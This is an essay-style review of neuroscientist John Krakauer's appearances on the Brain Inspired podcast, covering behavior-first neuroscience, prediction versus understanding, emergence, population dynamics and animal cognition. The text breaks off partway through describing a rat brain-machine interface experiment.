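# John Krakauer on the Brain Inspired podcast, 2019–2025

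## The first interview, 2019: study behavior before circuits

John Krakauer is a neurologist and neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University who studies how people control movement, learn motor skills and recover after a stroke. He also directs the Centre for Restorative Neurotechnology at the Champalimaud Foundation and is an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a center for research on complex systems. He is writing a book on the nature of intelligence, according to The Transmitter's profile page, *John W. Krakauer*.

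Brain Inspired is a podcast about neuroscience and artificial intelligence that Paul Middlebrooks, himself trained as a neuroscientist, started in July 2018. The episodes are long conversations with researchers, often an hour and a half or more. Krakauer has been a guest on six of them:

- BI 025 (25 January 2019), alone
- BI 077 and BI 078 (July 2020), with his brother David Krakauer, a complexity scientist at the Santa Fe Institute
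- BI 113 (September 2021), with David Barack, a philosopher and neuroscientist
- BI 182 (January 2024), alone
- BI 213 (June 2025), on a panel about representation

The show notes for Krakauer's first Brain Inspired episode, *BI 025 John Krakauer* (2019), list *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* first among the works discussed. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues published the paper in *Neuron* in 2017. The notes also link to an essay on it by Mark Humphries, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Nottingham, and list a book on scientific understanding by the philosopher Henk de Regt, whose ideas matter more in the 2020 episodes. The episode page has no transcript, so the paper is the best guide to the argument.

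### What a circuit can explain

The paper does not deny that circuits sometimes explain behavior. The standard example is the stretch reflex. A doctor's tap on the tendon below the kneecap briefly stretches the muscle at the front of the thigh. Sensors in that muscle, called muscle spindles, respond to the stretch, and sensory neurons carry the signal into the spinal cord. There they connect directly to motor neurons that make the same muscle contract, and the leg kicks. Branches of the same sensory neurons also excite inhibitory neurons, which quiet the motor neurons of the opposing muscle at the back of the thigh so that it doesn't resist the kick.

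Anyone who understands that diagram knows why the knee jerks. Explaining a behavior by showing which neurons connect to which is called a circuit explanation, or a Sherringtonian one, after Charles Sherrington, the physiologist who studied reflexes this way. In an April 2026 interview, published as The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 339*, Krakauer compared the reflex with a harder case and asked what the equivalent diagram would look like for a person's understanding of the word "justice". He doubts there will be one. He grants that the method applies to much more than the knee jerk, since a cat can still walk on a treadmill with its hind legs after surgeons have disconnected its spinal cord from its brain. But balance, uneven ground and the switch from walking to running all involve higher parts of the nervous system, which makes the diagram harder to draw.

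David Marr, who worked on vision, supplied terms for what such a diagram leaves out. He separated three questions about a system, now called Marr's levels: what task it performs (computation), what procedure it uses (algorithm), and what physical parts carry out that procedure (implementation). He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers.

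Hearing in the barn owl illustrates all three. The task is to tell in the dark whether a sound comes from the left or the right. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right, and in 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm that uses this delay. In his proposal, fibers of graded lengths carry the signal from each ear to a row of neurons, and each neuron fires only when the two signals arrive together. For any given delay, the difference in fiber length cancels it at one place in the row, so the position of the active neuron gives the direction of the sound. Physiologists later looked for these delay lines and coincidence detectors in the owl's brain and largely confirmed the prediction.

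### The order of work

Krakauer and colleagues conclude from cases like the owl that researchers should first analyze the task the animal has to solve. Then they should propose algorithms that could solve it and test these against detailed measurements of behavior. They should turn to the brain only after that, to find out which algorithm the animal uses and which cells carry it out. Krakauer and colleagues recommend this order "in most cases", and they expect neural results to feed back into the algorithms. They criticize papers that treat behavior as a hasty addition to a stack of neural techniques.

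One reason not to start with the neurons is that different nervous systems can do the same job differently, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Gerbils, like owls, locate sounds from left to right, but they use a different algorithm and a different circuit. So a scientist who has completely described one circuit still can't tell from it which features the task requires and which are peculiar to the species.

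Krakauer's own field has a messier example. When experimenters disturb people's reaching movements, people gradually correct for the disturbance. Their improvement can look like a single process of error correction, which researchers since Marr's early work have credited to the cerebellum. Behavioral experiments showed that the improvement also involves reinforcement of successful actions and deliberate strategy. How much each process contributes depends on the instructions and feedback people get. Somebody recording only from the cerebellum would have had little reason to suspect that reinforcement and strategy were involved.

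The choice of task also matters. Weakly electric fish generate an electric field and sense objects through distortions in it. For a long time experimenters applied distortions across the whole fish, as another fish does when it communicates, but prey distorts only a small region of the field. After investigators tracked fish catching prey in three dimensions and worked out what signal reached the brain, they began to apply local distortions. These revealed a filtering system in the hindbrain that processes local and whole-body distortions differently.

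Another objection concerns what interventions prove. Experimenters can use optogenetics, which switches neurons on and off with light, to show that a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behavior. They often then write that the circuit "underlies" or "mediates" the behavior. Krakauer and colleagues call these filler verbs, because they restate the causal finding in words that sound like an explanation. Their test is whether we know the rules a robot would need to perform the behavior, and knowing what switches it on and off can fall far short of that.

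They also warn against the mereological fallacy, which is crediting a part with something only the whole does. Their example is mirror neurons, cells in a monkey's premotor cortex that fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Some researchers took the firing to mean that the monkey understood the other's intention, and wrote as if the neurons themselves understood it. But these researchers had run no separate behavioral experiment to show that the monkey understood anything. Understanding was an interpretation of the recordings, and the field treated it as a result.

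The paper cites Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording's study *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) as an empirical demonstration. Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated chip from an old games machine as it ran three video games. They disabled transistors, measured what each transistor's activity was tuned to, recorded averaged local signals and reduced the activity of all the transistors to a few dimensions. None of these methods recovered the simple cycle, already known to engineers, in which the chip fetches, decodes and executes each instruction.

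This is decent support for a narrower claim than the paper's. As Krakauer and colleagues themselves point out, the "behavior" was ten seconds of activity with nobody playing. So the study shows that these methods failed when no hypothesis about the task guided them. It did not include the most important comparison, which is whether a second team would do better by starting from the game.

### Why people with Parkinson's disease move slowly

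The paper's example from Krakauer's laboratory is an experiment on bradykinesia, the slowness of movement that is a defining symptom of Parkinson's disease. The problem starts when neurons that supply dopamine die, and drugs that raise dopamine partly restore speed. This cell biology doesn't explain why a shortage of dopamine makes someone reach slowly rather than, for instance, inaccurately.

In 2007 Pietro Mazzoni, Anna Hristova and Krakauer compared two explanations. The first was that patients slow down because they would miss at a normal speed. The second, which the researchers favored, was that patients could move at a normal speed with normal accuracy but give more weight to the energy required.

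Seven patients and seven people of similar age without the disease slid one arm, supported on a cushion of air, across a table toward a target 6, 12 or 16 centimeters away. They could not see their hand. Each of seven conditions required a peak speed within a set band, from 17–37 up to 77–97 centimeters per second. Movements outside the band did not count, and each person continued until 20 movements had counted. Because the counted movements fell within the same speed bands for both groups, their accuracy could be compared fairly. The number of attempts served as a measure of how reluctant each person was to move at the required speed.

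At matched speeds the patients were about as accurate as the controls, with no significant difference in systematic error (p = 0.57) or scatter (p = 0.26). But the patients needed more attempts (p = 0.02), and the gap widened in conditions that called for harder acceleration and braking. Average acceleration tracked the power the arm used, so the three researchers interpreted the steeper rise in attempts as greater sensitivity to the energy a movement requires. Disease severity accounted for 86 percent of the variation in steepness among patients, though with only seven patients that figure deserves some caution. The patients moved at the same range of speeds as the controls but chose slow ones more often, so their slow attempts were not abnormal movements. The researchers concluded that bradykinesia reflects an implicit decision not to move fast.

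In 2015, other researchers gave mice an analogous task and found cells whose activity rose and fell with the vigor of movement. The cells were in the dorsal striatum, which receives input from dopamine neurons, and suppressing them with light reduced vigor. Krakauer and colleagues consider studying behavior first the right order, because the human experiment supplied the concept needed to interpret the mouse recordings.

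The conclusion about energy has held up less well than the sequence. In *Moving, fast and slow*, a review of the behavioral evidence, Herz and Brown (2023) agree that a problem with accuracy does not explain the slowness. But very slow movements use more energy than normal ones, because energy use grows with duration. People with Parkinson's disease use more energy to walk than healthy people do, and they are slow to relax a grip as well as to tighten it, although relaxing it slowly saves no energy. Herz and Brown also offer another possible explanation for the number of attempts. If a patient's speeds vary at random around a lower average, enough attempts will produce 20 fast ones, whether or not the patient is "unwilling". They doubt that a severely affected patient off medication could have finished the task. They suggest that patients instead have a general difficulty switching between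 holding still and moving.

So Krakauer's claim on The Jim Rutt Show that patients move slowly because they want to is stronger than the current evidence allows. The experiment seriously weakened the idea that patients slow down to stay accurate, but it didn't settle why they do move slowly. It's still a reasonable example of the method's value. Herz and Brown argue against the energy account with further observations of behavior, and they cite the 2017 paper when they call for a better understanding of patients' behavioral deficits.

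### The case for starting with the brain

The paper's message probably looked obvious to most psychologists, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?*, but neuroscientists immediately began arguing about it on Twitter and in journal clubs.

The fullest published case for the opposite order comes from György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist at New York University known for his work on the hippocampus. He wrote *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* in 2001, but a journal rejected it, and it wasn't published until 2020 (Buzsáki, 2020). He objects that neuroscientists take words such as "attention", "volition" and "imagination" from philosophy and everyday psychology, assume that each one names a real thing with clear boundaries, and then search for it in the brain. But people coined most of these words before neuroscience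 existed, and the brain may not divide up its work in the same way.

Buzsáki imagines a study of greed that finds changes in three brain areas. Other researchers could reply that the task measured avarice, selfishness or stinginess instead, and no brain scan would settle the matter. He therefore wants researchers to start with patterns of activity recorded from many neurons at once, and to use those patterns to define their terms for behavior. But he agrees with Krakauer that showing a brain area's "involvement" is not enough for a serious publication, and his 2020 preface lists the 2017 paper among works with similar ideas.

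David Poeppel, one of Krakauer's co-authors on that paper, and Federico Adolfi replied in the same journal with *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* (2020). They first argue that psychology has moved on from words like "greed". Language research, for example, uses syllables, phonemes and other units supported by several independent kinds of evidence, and experimenters have found neural counterparts for some of them.

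Poeppel and Adolfi then reverse the owl example, imagining a researcher who knows only that certain neurons in a bird's brainstem receive input through fibers whose lengths vary systematically, and who asks what this arrangement is for. They doubt that anyone would have measured the fibers so carefully without already having sound localization in mind. They make a similar point about Buzsáki's work on sharp wave ripples, bursts of activity in the hippocampus. He describes the physiology in detail, but he explains what the ripples do in psychological terms, such as exploring options and predicting outcomes. They also cite the microprocessor study and the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose complete wiring diagram has supported many good experiments but does not by itself explain how the worm behaves.

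I don't think either order clearly wins. Buzsáki's worry applies to behavior-first work too, since a researcher who divides up a behavior wrongly will look for the wrong things in the brain. The reply to him also has a weakness. If every success that began with neurons turns out to have had some behavioral idea behind it, then no success could count against the behavior-first view. Poeppel and Adolfi concede that the inside-out approach works in practice. They reject the idea that neural evidence ranks above behavioral evidence, or that anyone can describe a brain without assumptions about what it is for. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than a rule about what to study first.

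Krakauer's recent statements are closer to the weaker claim. He told The Jim Rutt Show that he does not want to curtail research at any level of detail, and that Marr's levels were mainly a convenient framework for the paper's point about sequence. He now describes a wiring diagram, of the worm or the fruit fly, as a library that researchers can consult once a behavioral experiment has given them a question. Some colleagues tell him that recurring patterns in the wiring could suggest hypotheses on their own. He answered "maybe" and said he was not fully convinced.

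## The 2020 and 2021 episodes: does predicting the brain amount to understanding it?

John Krakauer's next two appearances on Brain Inspired came from one long conversation with his brother David, which Middlebrooks split in two. Nearly an hour into *BI 077 David and John Krakauer* (2020), Middlebrooks told them about another recent guest, James DiCarlo, a neuroscientist at MIT. DiCarlo uses deep networks to predict how neurons in the visual system respond to images, and to design images that push those neurons to chosen levels of activity. By Middlebrooks's account, DiCarlo thinks understanding is prediction and control.

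John called DiCarlo "fantastic" but said this view was "a complete and utter cop-out". David called the view ridiculous. Neither had heard DiCarlo's episode, so they were responding to a summary a few sentences long.

### DiCarlo's case

DiCarlo puts it more carefully in GV's *MIT's James DiCarlo on Reverse-Engineering Human Sight with AI* (2023), where he lists three things science tries to do: explain, which for him means organizing the data we already have; predict the results of new experiments; and control, for example by repairing a broken system. He sees each network as a hypothesis about the machine inside the head, and his job as rejecting the ones that don't match. A verbal description of the visual system isn't enough for him, because nobody can run it and compare its output with the brain's.

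The networks he uses have many layers. Each artificial neuron adds up weighted signals from a small patch of the layer below, and the network repeats the same operation across the whole image. Early layers pick out features such as edges, and later ones combine them into whole objects. DiCarlo told GV that these models cover only about the first 200 milliseconds of a glance and the central 10 degrees of vision. Most lack the feedback connections that anatomists find in the brain, and they probably don't learn the way the visual system does.

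The evidence for control comes from *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, a paper listed in the notes to Brain Inspired's *BI 075 Jim DiCarlo* (2020). DiCarlo and his colleagues used a network to generate images that made chosen sites in a middle stage of monkeys' visual system more active than natural images do. This is a harder test than fitting old recordings, because the images were new to both the monkeys and the model.

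Making the networks bigger has helped less than one might have expected. In a 2025 paper, Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf compared more than 600 vision models trained under controlled conditions. With scale, the models' behavior on recognition tasks kept getting closer to that of primates, but their match to recorded neurons leveled off. So a model can get better at predicting what an animal does without getting better at predicting its neurons, and anyone who equates prediction with understanding has to specify whether they mean predicting behavior or predicting neurons.

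### What the brothers want in addition

David defines prediction as getting the relation between inputs and outputs right for cases outside the original data. A weather model, for example, takes a place and a time and returns a temperature. Understanding the relation requires being able to construct it or explain why it works. He imagines a student who copies the exam answers of a classmate who always gets A's. The rule "copy this person" predicts success very well, even though the student understands nothing.

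The example doesn't quite fit DiCarlo's models, because a student who copies from a classmate can't answer without the classmate, while the networks can handle images that nobody has seen before. It fits the scientist better, since she can get the right answer from her model every time without knowing why it is right.

That is close to John's complaint, which he takes from the philosopher Henk de Regt. De Regt calls a theory intelligible if a skilled user can see what follows from it without doing the full calculation. The physicist Paul Dirac described understanding an equation in much the same way. On this view, scientists need intelligible theories because they reason with them to explain particular phenomena and think of new experiments.

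John's best example comes from quantum mechanics. In the 1920s, Werner Heisenberg wrote the theory in terms of matrices and Erwin Schrödinger in terms of waves. The two versions make the same predictions, but physicists could picture the waves and think with them, while they could only use the matrices to calculate numbers. If two theories can predict equally well but differ in how much they let people understand, then understanding must involve more than prediction.

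This seems right, but it doesn't settle the dispute with DiCarlo. De Regt's test depends on the user's skill, as John stresses when Middlebrooks asks whether people can gain understanding through practice. A researcher who has worked with vision networks for ten years may be able to guess what one will do with a new image before running it. If so, the network is at least partly intelligible to that researcher.

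John doesn't object to opaque models in themselves, but he suggests that building them might be a separate discipline from science, one whose models fit the world better but explain it less. He credits an earlier guest, evidently the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, with the distinction between seeking truth and seeking understanding. In *BI 072 Mazviita Chirimuuta* (2020), she argues that the best predictive models may provide less understanding.

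By the end of *BI 078 David and John Krakauer* (2020), John was noticeably less critical of the vision models. He had read an argument by Rosa Cao, a philosopher, and Dan Yamins, a neuroscientist who has worked with DiCarlo. They propose that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. A network trained only to recognize images predicts the activity of visual neurons better than earlier models did, perhaps because evolution and training both arrived at one of the few solutions that work. John thought Cao and Yamins made "a good case".

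David hadn't read the paper and bet that it was wrong, because any input-output function can be realized in infinitely many ways. That is true, but evolution or training might never find most of them. Gokce and Schrimpf's plateau is a more serious problem for Cao and Yamins, since better recognizers should keep getting closer to the brain. But an imperfect score is hard to interpret. Aran Nayebi, who also models brains with neural networks, pointed out on Brain Inspired (2025) that a mismatch may reflect a bad model or just natural variation between brains.

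### Flowing water and boiling water

If nobody can follow a brain or a network connection by connection, a simpler description might still work. David's account of emergence in BI 077 says when it would. Scientists often replace many microscopic details with a few averages, which is called coarse-graining. David speaks of emergence when the averages predict their own future as well as they would with the microscopic details added. In symbols, if M is the averaged state now, M′ is the averaged state later and m is the full microscopic state, then

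P(M′ | M) = P(M′ | M, m).

His example is water. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to predict how water flows smoothly through a pipe. These equations include density, pressure and viscosity but not molecules, and adding molecules would not improve the prediction. But physicists do need the energies of interaction between molecules to explain why water boils at a certain temperature. So whether the molecular details matter depends on the question.

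Where the averaged theory is good enough, it has practical advantages too. A computer can run it, and it has few enough free parameters to estimate from data. People can also use it to work out what to measure, which they could not have done from the molecules alone.

David then said that for many of the systems he and his colleagues study, he isn't sure anyone knows whether they are dealing with the flow or the boiling. John agreed, which is a large concession because his case against circuit explanations of thought depends on thinking being like flow. Neither brother offered a way to tell in advance which of the two a system resembles.

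John's own example has the same limit. Marsupial moles and golden moles evolved separately, yet both have snouts, claws and bodies built for burrowing. The demands of digging explain the shared shape, and the details of how each animal develops would only distract from that. David replied that both also have five-digit limbs under the skin, as whales do, and that these are explained by common descent, not digging.

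The brothers also disagree about how much the connection between levels matters. David wants to know why an averaged theory works, as physicists did when they derived the gas laws from the statistics of molecules. John is happier to use the best level and move on. In BI 078 he points to the equations for the nerve impulse that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952, which describe changes in voltage and in the permeability of the cell membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley did not yet know about ion channels, the proteins responsible for these changes. John thinks the later discovery of the channels reassures us that the equations have a foundation but adds nothing to the explanation.

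David offered Darwin as a similar case, since natural selection survived although Darwin was wrong about inheritance. But the example is less helpful to John than it seems. Darwin thought that the traits of two parents blend in their offspring, which would steadily remove the variation that selection needs, so later biologists had to replace his account of inheritance. An explanation of a mole's claws may not mention the details of inheritance, but whether it could be true depended on them.

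### Can a trained network stay opaque?

Timothy Lillicrap, a researcher at DeepMind, and Konrad Kording, co-author of the microprocessor study, recommend giving up on understanding the trained network and trying to understand what produced it instead. As John summarizes their position, the learning rule and the objective fit on half a page, and that may be all the understanding we get. David gives the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, in which a very simple learning rule produced an elaborate and opaque player.

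John isn't satisfied with this, because a learning rule explains how a network acquired an ability, and he wants to know how the network uses it. Someone who knows that practice and reward made a person good at switching between tasks still doesn't know what happens when that person switches.

Uri Hasson, a neuroscientist at Princeton, takes a more radical view, called "direct fit". He argues that the brain has so many adjustable connections, and ordinary life provides so many examples, that almost any new situation falls between ones the brain has already met. The brain can then respond by interpolating, without needing a simple inner model of the world. He suggests that neuroscientists came to believe in such models partly because their experiments were so simple. If an animal is only ever shown a single bar in a dark room, a simple theory will seem to explain its brain.

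John accepts that this may be true of much of what the brain does, but he has two replies. The first is that Hasson himself doesn't extend the claim to cognition, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, expected cognition to be the last thing AI would achieve. This was a reasonable argument in 2020, but it's much weaker now that networks trained on enormous amounts of data do a good deal of reasoning.

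His other reply is that an opaque system may also have a description people can think with, as quantum mechanics had both matrices and waves. He hopes that psychological terms will turn out to be the right coarse-graining of the brain, but admits that this may be "just hopeful thinking". David compares such terms to programming languages, since nobody in computer science thinks the only way to understand a program is to read it in ones and zeros. The comparison omits compilers, which engineers build to make sure that a line of Python corresponds to what the machine does. Nothing similar guarantees that "attention" corresponds to anything in the brain. Buzsáki had the same worry about starting from psychology's vocabulary.

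Work on artificial networks gives some evidence about whether John's hope is realistic. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, with the count returning to zero after 112. The network turned the numbers into rotations around a circle and combined them using trigonometric identities. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined how one of the company's language models wrote rhyming couplets. Candidate rhymes were often active in the model before it began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed one, the model wrote a line that led to a different word.

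These results weaken the idea that trained networks must stay opaque. They also count against John's remark in BI 078 that we will never look at the connections of the prefrontal cortex, or of a deep network, and see what it is doing. Nanda's team did more or less that, though with a tiny network and a task they already understood. Still, both groups described their networks in the way John hopes for, in terms of rotations and planned words instead of long lists of weights. The Anthropic researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so most of what large networks do was still unexplained.

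### Thinking with trajectories

Middlebrooks kept asking for an intermediate level that would connect brain to mind. He didn't expect to match a feeling directly to a list of a million neurons. Krakauer proposed the state-space trajectory as that level.

Suppose an experimenter records from 100 neurons while a monkey prepares to reach for a target. Each neuron's firing rate is one axis of a 100-dimensional space, and the group's activity at any moment is a point in that space. As the activity changes, the point traces a path. The neurons' firing rates tend to vary together, so a few dimensions usually capture most of the variation, and the experimenter can draw the path on a page.

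Mark Churchland and Krishna Shenoy studied the planning and execution of movement this way. Churchland told John that he had looked at so many trajectories that he had begun to think with them. This impressed John, because it is what de Regt asks of an intelligible theory. John compares the trajectories to Feynman diagrams, the sketches physicists use to reason about particles. He also notes that different animals produce similar trajectories, although no neuron in one monkey corresponds exactly to a neuron in another. Eve Marder found a similar pattern in the small group of neurons that drives a crustacean's stomach, where the rhythm stays the same while the contributions of individual cells vary widely.

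David liked trajectories, but said in BI 078 that they show where the activity goes without showing what the system is trying to achieve. For that he wanted a further theory that identifies what the system maximizes, such as the information it carries about the world. John answered that one may not need to mention neurons at all at that level.

David's most unusual claim, that mind does not emerge from brain, also rests on the idea of purpose. An organism's body fits its way of life because natural selection shaped it, and a computer runs useful software because a programmer wrote it. In both cases, something outside the object connects its matter to its function. David thinks the environment does this for minds, so he considers the question of how mind emerges from brain incomplete. John replied that this resembled Lillicrap and Kording's position, and that the environment may explain how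 a brain came to be able to remember an errand through several interruptions, but not how the brain does it. David conceded the point and said he was answering a different question.

They disagreed more sharply about functionalism, the view that a mental capacity depends on how a system is organized rather than what it is made of. David accepted a strong version. Radio and optical telescopes do the same job using different principles, and he saw no reason why minds should be different. John had been a functionalist "by default", but his work with David Barack had made him less sure. He thought the dynamics that matter might need properties that, so far, only living tissue has. The only comparable case David could think of was problems that only a quantum computer could solve in a reasonable time, and he knew of no similar limit for minds. Even so, John said that a robot able to plan, learn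 from a single example and grasp basic physics and social life would have a mind as far as he was concerned. He discussed functionalism again in 2024.

Middlebrooks then asked whether a mind could run at any speed. David answered that living things often exploit timing, such as the rate at which a molecule decays, but that timing isn't always necessary. Once trained, DeepMind's Go program solves hard problems with no interesting internal timing. John pointed out that the upper levels of a hierarchy work more slowly, so a person plans for college over years while a reflex is over in a moment. He also recalled Oliver Sacks's story about a patient with Parkinson's disease who seemed frozen in the waiting room and, when asked, said he was on his way to scratching his nose. The patient apparently didn't feel he was taking long. The feeling of time may depend on how fast the body works, but the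 brothers had only anecdotes and a rough analogy with heart rates to support this.

### Two views of the cognitive brain

Krakauer and David Barack published *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* in April 2021. They discussed the paper that September on the Brain Inspired episode *BI 113 David Barack and John Krakauer*. The longest parts of that discussion were about populations of neurons and what counts as a representation.

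The paper contrasts two ways of explaining thought. The Sherringtonian view extends the circuit explanation of the stretch reflex to thought. The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, who showed in 1982 how a network could store memories as stable patterns of activity across all its units. This view explains thought by the spaces in which a neural population's activity moves and the paths it takes through them.

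Both views allow that neurons and populations matter, but they differ over what belongs in the first answer to a question. If someone asks why a window broke, the first answer should include the speed of the ball. The throw explains that speed, so it belongs in the answer to a further question. Barack and Krakauer treat the brain's wiring like the throw. It helps to explain the trajectories, which in turn explain the thinking.

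One of their main examples is a memory experiment. Monkeys saw two pictures in sequence and later had to recognize the sequence or pick the pictures in the right order. Other researchers had recorded from the prefrontal cortex during the task and estimated how many independent ways the population's activity could vary. This number was lower when the monkeys made mistakes. The difference disappeared when the analysis left out neurons that respond to combinations of conditions in a nonlinear way. Barack and Krakauer conclude that the population had less capacity to represent the task on error trials, which helps to explain the errors, and that no single neuron would have shown this.

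The result is interesting, but it's open to a complaint from Krakauer's own 2017 paper. Someone who knew only that fewer dimensions went along with mistakes could not build a robot that remembers pictures, or one that forgets them the way monkeys do. Barack and Krakauer partly acknowledge this. They write that the field still needs a theory of what operations these trajectories carry out, and that describing the dynamics mathematically does not connect them to the problem the animal has to solve.

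They also allow that Sherringtonian explanations, which are based on circuits, may suit older structures such as the spinal cord and brainstem, while flexible thinking in the cortex may need Hopfieldian ones. The two kinds of system have to exchange signals, and the paper calls for a theory of how they do it.

Other neuroscientists doubt that the contrast is so deep. In a 2023 review, Christopher Langdon, Mikhail Genkin and Tatiana Engel describe systems in which researchers have found the wiring that produces a simple population pattern. The clearest example is the fruit fly's sense of direction. As the fly turns, the population activity of its direction neurons moves around a ring. The neurons are also physically arranged in a ring, and their connections keep one patch active. Langdon and colleagues argue that researchers need to describe both the wiring and the population activity, because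 testing whether a trajectory causes behavior requires knowing which cells and connections to change. The same year, Lin, Ghosh and colleagues organized a conference debate that included Engel, Barack and Krakauer (*Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*).

The fly example shows that a trajectory and a circuit diagram can together explain the same ability. It doesn't refute Barack and Krakauer, who could call the fly's wiring a second-level explanation and point out that a sense of direction is very different from reasoning. Whether human planning can also be explained in both ways is the question David raised about water, and answering it will take experiments on the cortex.

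## The 2024 interview: animal minds, language models and general AI

Krakauer returned to the podcast alone in January 2024. Middlebrooks had suggested an annual list of grievances, and much of *BI 182* (2024) is about Krakauer's grievance with researchers who hope to explain human thinking by starting with something simpler.

The episode begins with Krakauer's research on the circuits behind hemiparesis, the weakness on one side of the body that often follows a stroke. Patients lose strength and dexterity. Their muscles can also become stiff, and several joints can move together when they want to move only one. Krakauer traces these symptoms to damage in the corticospinal tract, which runs from the cortex to the spinal cord and, he says, controls all the other controllers of movement. To explain the symptoms, he and his colleagues have to work out which parts of the circuits connect to each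 other, and how strongly.

Krakauer doesn't expect this approach to explain higher cognition, meaning thinking that isn't tied to present sensation or movement. One reason is that people with locked-in syndrome can't move their bodies, yet some could compose a whole novel in their heads. He also cited a 1917 passage in which Sherrington and a colleague described a chimpanzee that seemed surprised when its arm stopped working. These cases show that thought can survive the loss of movement, but not that it could have developed without movement, since the patients had been able to move for years beforehand.

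### Starting from movement, cells or physics

Krakauer had several research programs in mind. Supporters of embodied cognition treat thinking as an outgrowth of perception and action, and many of them deny that the mind works with inner symbols. Some biologists look for the principles of intelligence in single cells and simple organisms. The neuroscientist Karl Friston looks for them in something close to physics. Krakauer admires much of this work but thinks human thought also needs its own psychology, because "you're just not going to get everything out of one place".

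Middlebrooks was more sympathetic to embodied views. He suggested that it can help to see thinking as internal movement, at least for understanding how it evolved, and he doubted that many people in the field would really disagree with Krakauer. Krakauer answered, "Are you joking?" In his view, the main claim of embodied cognition is that cognition doesn't need mental representations, and its proponents add qualifications only when pressed.

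Middlebrooks then pointed out that Krakauer calls himself a pluralist, someone who thinks science should approach a question from many levels, but was now favoring one. Krakauer replied that he objects to reductionism presented as pluralism. If the principles all come from cells and human thought is just a more complicated application of them, psychology has nothing left to do except fill in details. He also distrusts the phrase "more complicated", because calling a plane a more complicated car doesn't explain how it flies.

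This is a fair answer to the charge, but it doesn't show that the simpler programs will fail. Krakauer's confidence that they will fail depends mostly on his beliefs about animals.

### Pac-Man and feathers

Middlebrooks argued for a continuum of intelligence across species. Crows use tools and a slime mold can solve a maze, and the more biologists learn about such species, the more continuous intelligence looks to him, in function as well as anatomy.

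Krakauer asked him to imagine an alien watching a game of Ms. Pac-Man. The ghosts chase her, and sometimes she chases them. The alien could reasonably conclude that both sides are intelligent and have goals. But a person controls Ms. Pac-Man and a few lines of code control the ghosts, and the two procedures have nothing in common. So similar behavior doesn't show that two creatures use a similar algorithm.

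His other example came from Thom Scott-Phillips, who studies the evolution of communication. Feathers keep birds warm and also let them fly. The structure is continuous across the two uses, but flying isn't a more advanced form of keeping warm. Similarly, the human brain can be built from the same tissue as a chimpanzee's and still do something new with it.

Krakauer finds it odd that many scientists accept a sharp break for language but nowhere else. He cites Ev Fedorenko's research, which separates language from thought in the brain, and Scott-Phillips's argument that using language requires a special kind of inference about what other people intend. He concludes that language is evidence of an unusual mental ability that people already had, not the source of that ability.

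Both examples count against inferring shared thinking from shared behavior or shared tissue, but they can't establish that the thinking differs either. The alien would also be wrong to assume that two players must use different methods because they look different. Only experiments on particular species can settle whether they think alike.

### What an animal would need to imagine

The human ability that interests Krakauer most is deliberately calling something to mind and thinking about it. He sees no other explanation for how people can close their eyes, imagine standing at their front door, and mentally walk through their home. They do the same when they see a couch in a shop and realize it won't fit in the living room. He said there "isn't a shred of evidence yet" that any other species can do this.

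Krakauer concedes that people often don't bother. He finds his hotel room by remembering a fire extinguisher and a few turns, which he considers closer to what a mouse does. Middlebrooks thinks people behave this way most of the time.

The dispute over animals depends on a distinction from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from reward. Suppose a learner starts in a lobby with two doors. The first leads through rooms 1 and 3 to room 5, which contains $10. The second leads through rooms 2 and 4 to room 6, which contains $50.

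A model-free learner keeps a score for each choice and adjusts it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the score for action a in situation s, r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and α sets the size of the adjustment. This version leaves out the usual discount for delayed rewards. After enough trips, the second door has the higher score, and the learner chooses that door without any record of what lies beyond it.

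A model-based learner remembers which room leads to which and what each one contains, and works out a route when it needs one. The two learners behave differently when something changes. Suppose each learner starts in room 3 and walks on to room 5, which now holds $100. Back in the lobby, the model-based learner can work out at once that the first door is better. The model-free learner still has the old score for that door and has to make the trip again to update it.

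There are also methods in between. The successor representation stores how often each room tends to follow the current one, M(s, s′), and multiplies this by the current rewards:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

It adjusts immediately when the money moves. But if rooms 3 and 4 swap destinations, its record of what follows what is out of date. Krakauer thinks animals get by with clever shortcuts like this one. Asked about model-based learning in the animal world, he said, "I don't think it exists", and he thinks scientists keep looking for it partly because the mathematics is fun.

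Krakauer particularly criticized the claim that a rat pausing at a fork "imagines" going left or right. He accepts neural evidence that rats learn the hidden structure of a maze and can use it to choose a path, but not the conclusion that the rat is therefore considering its options. When Middlebrooks said that scientists have to use some words and can't be that careful, Krakauer answered that it's very hard to design an animal experiment that rules out an unconscious algorithm.

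### Rats, monkeys and a bonobo

Two months before the interview, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) reported an experiment in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*. They recorded from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when a rat is in a particular spot. Rats first ran on a treadmill to reach goals in a virtual arena, and the researchers trained a decoder to infer the rats' location from the cells' activity. The researchers then disconnected the treadmill, so that a rat could move through the arena only by producing the place-cell activity associated with other locations.

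Three rats learned to do this, and a fourth failed. They took 15.1 seconds on average to reach a goal, compared with 6.9 seconds when running, and the decoder added a few seconds. In a second task, the rat stayed in the center, steered an object to the goal and held it there. Some rats held it for many seconds without moving the treadmill.

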